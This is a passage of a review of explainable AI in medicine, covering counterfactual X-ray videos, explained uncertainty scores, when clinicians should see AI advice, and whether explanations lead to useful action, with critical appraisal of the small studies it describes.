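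*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) comes closer to clinical use, though it included only two radiologists. They rated their confidence in 240 positive predictions from a classifier, half of which were wrong. They rated each prediction from 1 to 5 twice, once with three kinds of gradient-based heatmap and once with a counterfactual. The counterfactuals were short videos made with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an X-ray into a list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The software gradually shifted those numbers to lower the classifier's score and rebuilt the image at each step, so the feature behind the prediction slowly faded or shrank.

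| Flags | Change in confidence when right | Change in confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All six findings | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | +0.23 | −0.03 |

Overall, the videos made the radiologists slightly more confident in correct flags (p = 0.01) but did not help them reject wrong ones. The results for masses look better. The classifier sometimes mistook a port (a small device implanted under the skin to deliver drugs) for a mass, and the video made the mistake obvious by showing the port shrinking. But the study reports results for six findings separately, so one or two could easily look promising by chance. The radiologists also never rated flags shown without an explanation.

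Counterfactuals have a problem that heatmaps don't, because they show the doctor an image of something that never existed. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* tested how realistic generated retinal images were by asking seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers to pick the artificial image out of three. A realistic counterfactual is easier to read, but it isn't necessarily faithful or useful. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) tries to limit what the software can invent by drawing on a stored collection of image regions that explain the classifier's positive answers on training images. It compares the results with GANterfactual and a newer diffusion method.

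How much to alter the image also depends on the user. Mertes and colleagues trained their generators to produce images that the classifier would assign to the opposite class with high confidence, because large changes are easier for lay people to see. They expect experts to find such images exaggerated. An image altered just enough to change the classifier's answer would be more relevant to a radiologist judging a borderline case, but the difference might be hard to see.

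### How uncertain the AI is, and about what

An uncertainty score can help a doctor decide whether to rely on the AI for a particular patient or investigate further. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, confidence scores separated correct flags from incorrect ones better than heatmaps did. But a single number doesn't show the doctor what to investigate.

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, propose a score that can be broken down into parts. Their model compresses an image into a set of features and uses these to make its prediction. A second network tries to rebuild the image from the same features. If it rebuilds some part badly, the model has probably seen few images like it. The method gives more weight to errors in the parts that matter most to the prediction:

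$$U = \sum_j w_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

Here *x_j* is the original value of pixel *j*, *x̂_j* is the rebuilt value, and *w_j* is the pixel's share of the total attribution, ignoring signs. Suppose an image has two regions with rebuilding errors of 0.1 and 0.6. If the prediction depends mostly on the first, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15. With the weights reversed, it is 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.55. Colouring each region by its term gives a map of where the uncertainty comes from.

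The weights can make a diffuse map more specific. In one of the paper's examples, the unweighted map highlighted every cell in a blood image, while the weighted map highlighted the oddly shaped nucleus of the cell in question. This is a single selected image, so it doesn't show how often the method works this well.

The paper's most practical example uses a man's health record rather than an image. A model wrongly predicted lung cancer, with high uncertainty, and the method traced much of the uncertainty to the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist pointed out that the doctor would need to know how much he smoked. Unlike most heatmaps, this explanation suggests a specific question to ask the patient.

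Wang and colleagues then tested the method with five medical experts, who looked at nine images of blood cells. The AI's prediction was right on three of them and wrong on six. The experts first saw each prediction with only an uncertainty score, and agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. After seeing the explanation, they tended to become more confident in right predictions and less confident in wrong ones with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and in four responses the experts became more confident.

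Five experts are too few to show reliably how common such mistakes are. Even if all 30 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% agreement rate would run from about 25% to 58%. But each expert gave six of the responses, so they were not independent, and one person who agreed with everything or with nothing could shift the rate by 20 percentage points. The researchers also chose low uncertainty scores for half of the wrong predictions, which encouraged the experts to agree. Nobody saw the predictions without a score, so we can't tell whether the scores prevented or caused any mistakes.

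The study shows that some experts still agree with wrong predictions when they are given uncertainty scores. It is weaker evidence that explaining the uncertainty helps, because the experts reported only whether their confidence rose, fell or stayed the same, and did not make a new decision.

### Before or after the doctor's own judgment

The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied both with eight professional sleep scorers in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Scorers mark arousals, or brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. An AI suggested where arousals began. The opaque version showed only these suggestions, while the transparent version also showed the AI's confidence over time, the threshold for a suggestion, and the signals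 that had contributed most. Scorers used each version both from the start and as a check after they had scored the recording themselves.

When scorers used the AI as a check, their median performance on individual arousals was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the opaque one. Checking took longer, and most participants preferred having the AI's help from the start. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

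The 30% figure is hard to interpret because each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI was better on some recordings than others. The table gives the AI's F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to finding arousals than to avoiding false suggestions.

| Condition | AI's F2 score on the recording |
|---|---|
| Transparent, as a check | 0.85 |
| Opaque, as a check | 0.79 |
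| Opaque, from the start | 0.80 |
| Transparent, from the start | 0.74 |

The AI performed best on the recording that scorers checked with the transparent version, so some or all of the advantage could have come from better suggestions. Kraft and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions, but that doesn't solve this problem. A fairer design would have rotated the recordings among the conditions.

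The measure of performance also favoured the AI, because it was based on the same set of clinical annotations that the researchers had used to train the AI. Sleep scorers disagree a great deal about arousals, and without AI their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A scorer who learned to follow the AI would match the clinic's annotations more closely without necessarily becoming more accurate.

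Such explanations can be hard to judge. One of the transparent version's displays ranked breathing movements and pulse as the AI's most important signals, although scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. The AI may have learned to use signs that accompany arousals. Or the ranking may be wrong, because the method compared the recordings with random noise, which Kraft and colleagues say can produce artefacts.

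Having scorers finish their own work before seeing the AI's resembles cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes users think before they accept advice, for example by requiring them to record their own answer first. According to Kraft and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people often deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, unless the interface contained such a mechanism. Cognitive forcing addresses over-reliance directly, and it works with any kind of explanation or none.

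The drawback is that people may anchor on their first answer even when the AI's is better. Spitzer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which general practitioners became more accurate if they received diagnostic suggestions before forming a hypothesis, but gained little from suggestions that came later.

Whether doctors should answer first therefore depends partly on how accurate the AI is. Suppose that answering first lowers their acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40%, and of right advice from 95% to 90%. If the AI is right on 70 of 100 films, doctors avoid six mistakes and lose 3.5 correct answers, a net gain of 2.5. If it is right on 90, they avoid two mistakes and lose 4.5 correct answers, a net loss of 2.5. With these figures, doctors break even when the AI is 80% accurate.

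In some systems, the doctor's first judgment also determines the advice. AuntMinnie reports on a study in which 12 readers described 40 brain MRI scans and named their top three diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then made suggestions based on those descriptions, and the accuracy of its suggestions closely followed the quality of the descriptions. If a reader overlooks a lesion, such a system is unlikely to help much, because it receives only her description of the scan.

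### From information to action

These studies measure different things: accuracy, confidence, predictions of the AI's answer, and agreement with it. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) proposes a more consistent starting point, in which developers state what action they expect each piece of information to lead to, then check whether users take it.

Mansi and colleagues interviewed nine doctors and five teachers to find out what actions users have in mind. The doctors imagined using an AI that recommended drug doses for a hospital patient, and described what they would want to know and do. From the interviews, the researchers catalogued 12 categories of information and 60 actions. Some actions take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record or messaging a colleague, and others outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. A third group consists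 of changes of mind, such as trusting the AI more.

Counting trust as an action is reasonable in a catalogue of what users do, but users can trust without deciding better, so a study also has to measure whether the action improved the decision. The catalogue comes from 14 people and a task without images, so radiologists may need to add to it.

The approach is still useful for planning a test. The table applies it to several explanations a doctor might see when the AI has flagged a port as a mass on a chest X-ray.

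| Explanation | Intended action | What a study should count |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap marking the port | Look again at that spot | Wrong flags rejected, and real masses noticed only on the second look |
| Text describing "a round, dense opacity" | Check each feature on the film | Wrong flags rejected, and right flags rejected by mistake |
| Video in which the port shrinks | Reject the flag | The same, compared with doctors who see only the flag |
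| High uncertainty around the port | Compare an earlier film or order a CT scan | Diagnoses corrected, and unnecessary scans |
| Diffuse map | None in particular | Any change from the flag alone |

The text could easily mislead here. A port can also look round and dense, so the description would be true of the film even though the diagnosis was wrong. The video shows the AI's mistake much more clearly. But most radiologists would recognise a port at once and reject the flag without any explanation, so the video might not change any diagnoses. It would be more useful to a doctor who rarely reads chest X-rays, or to a developer, who could add more films with ports to the training data.
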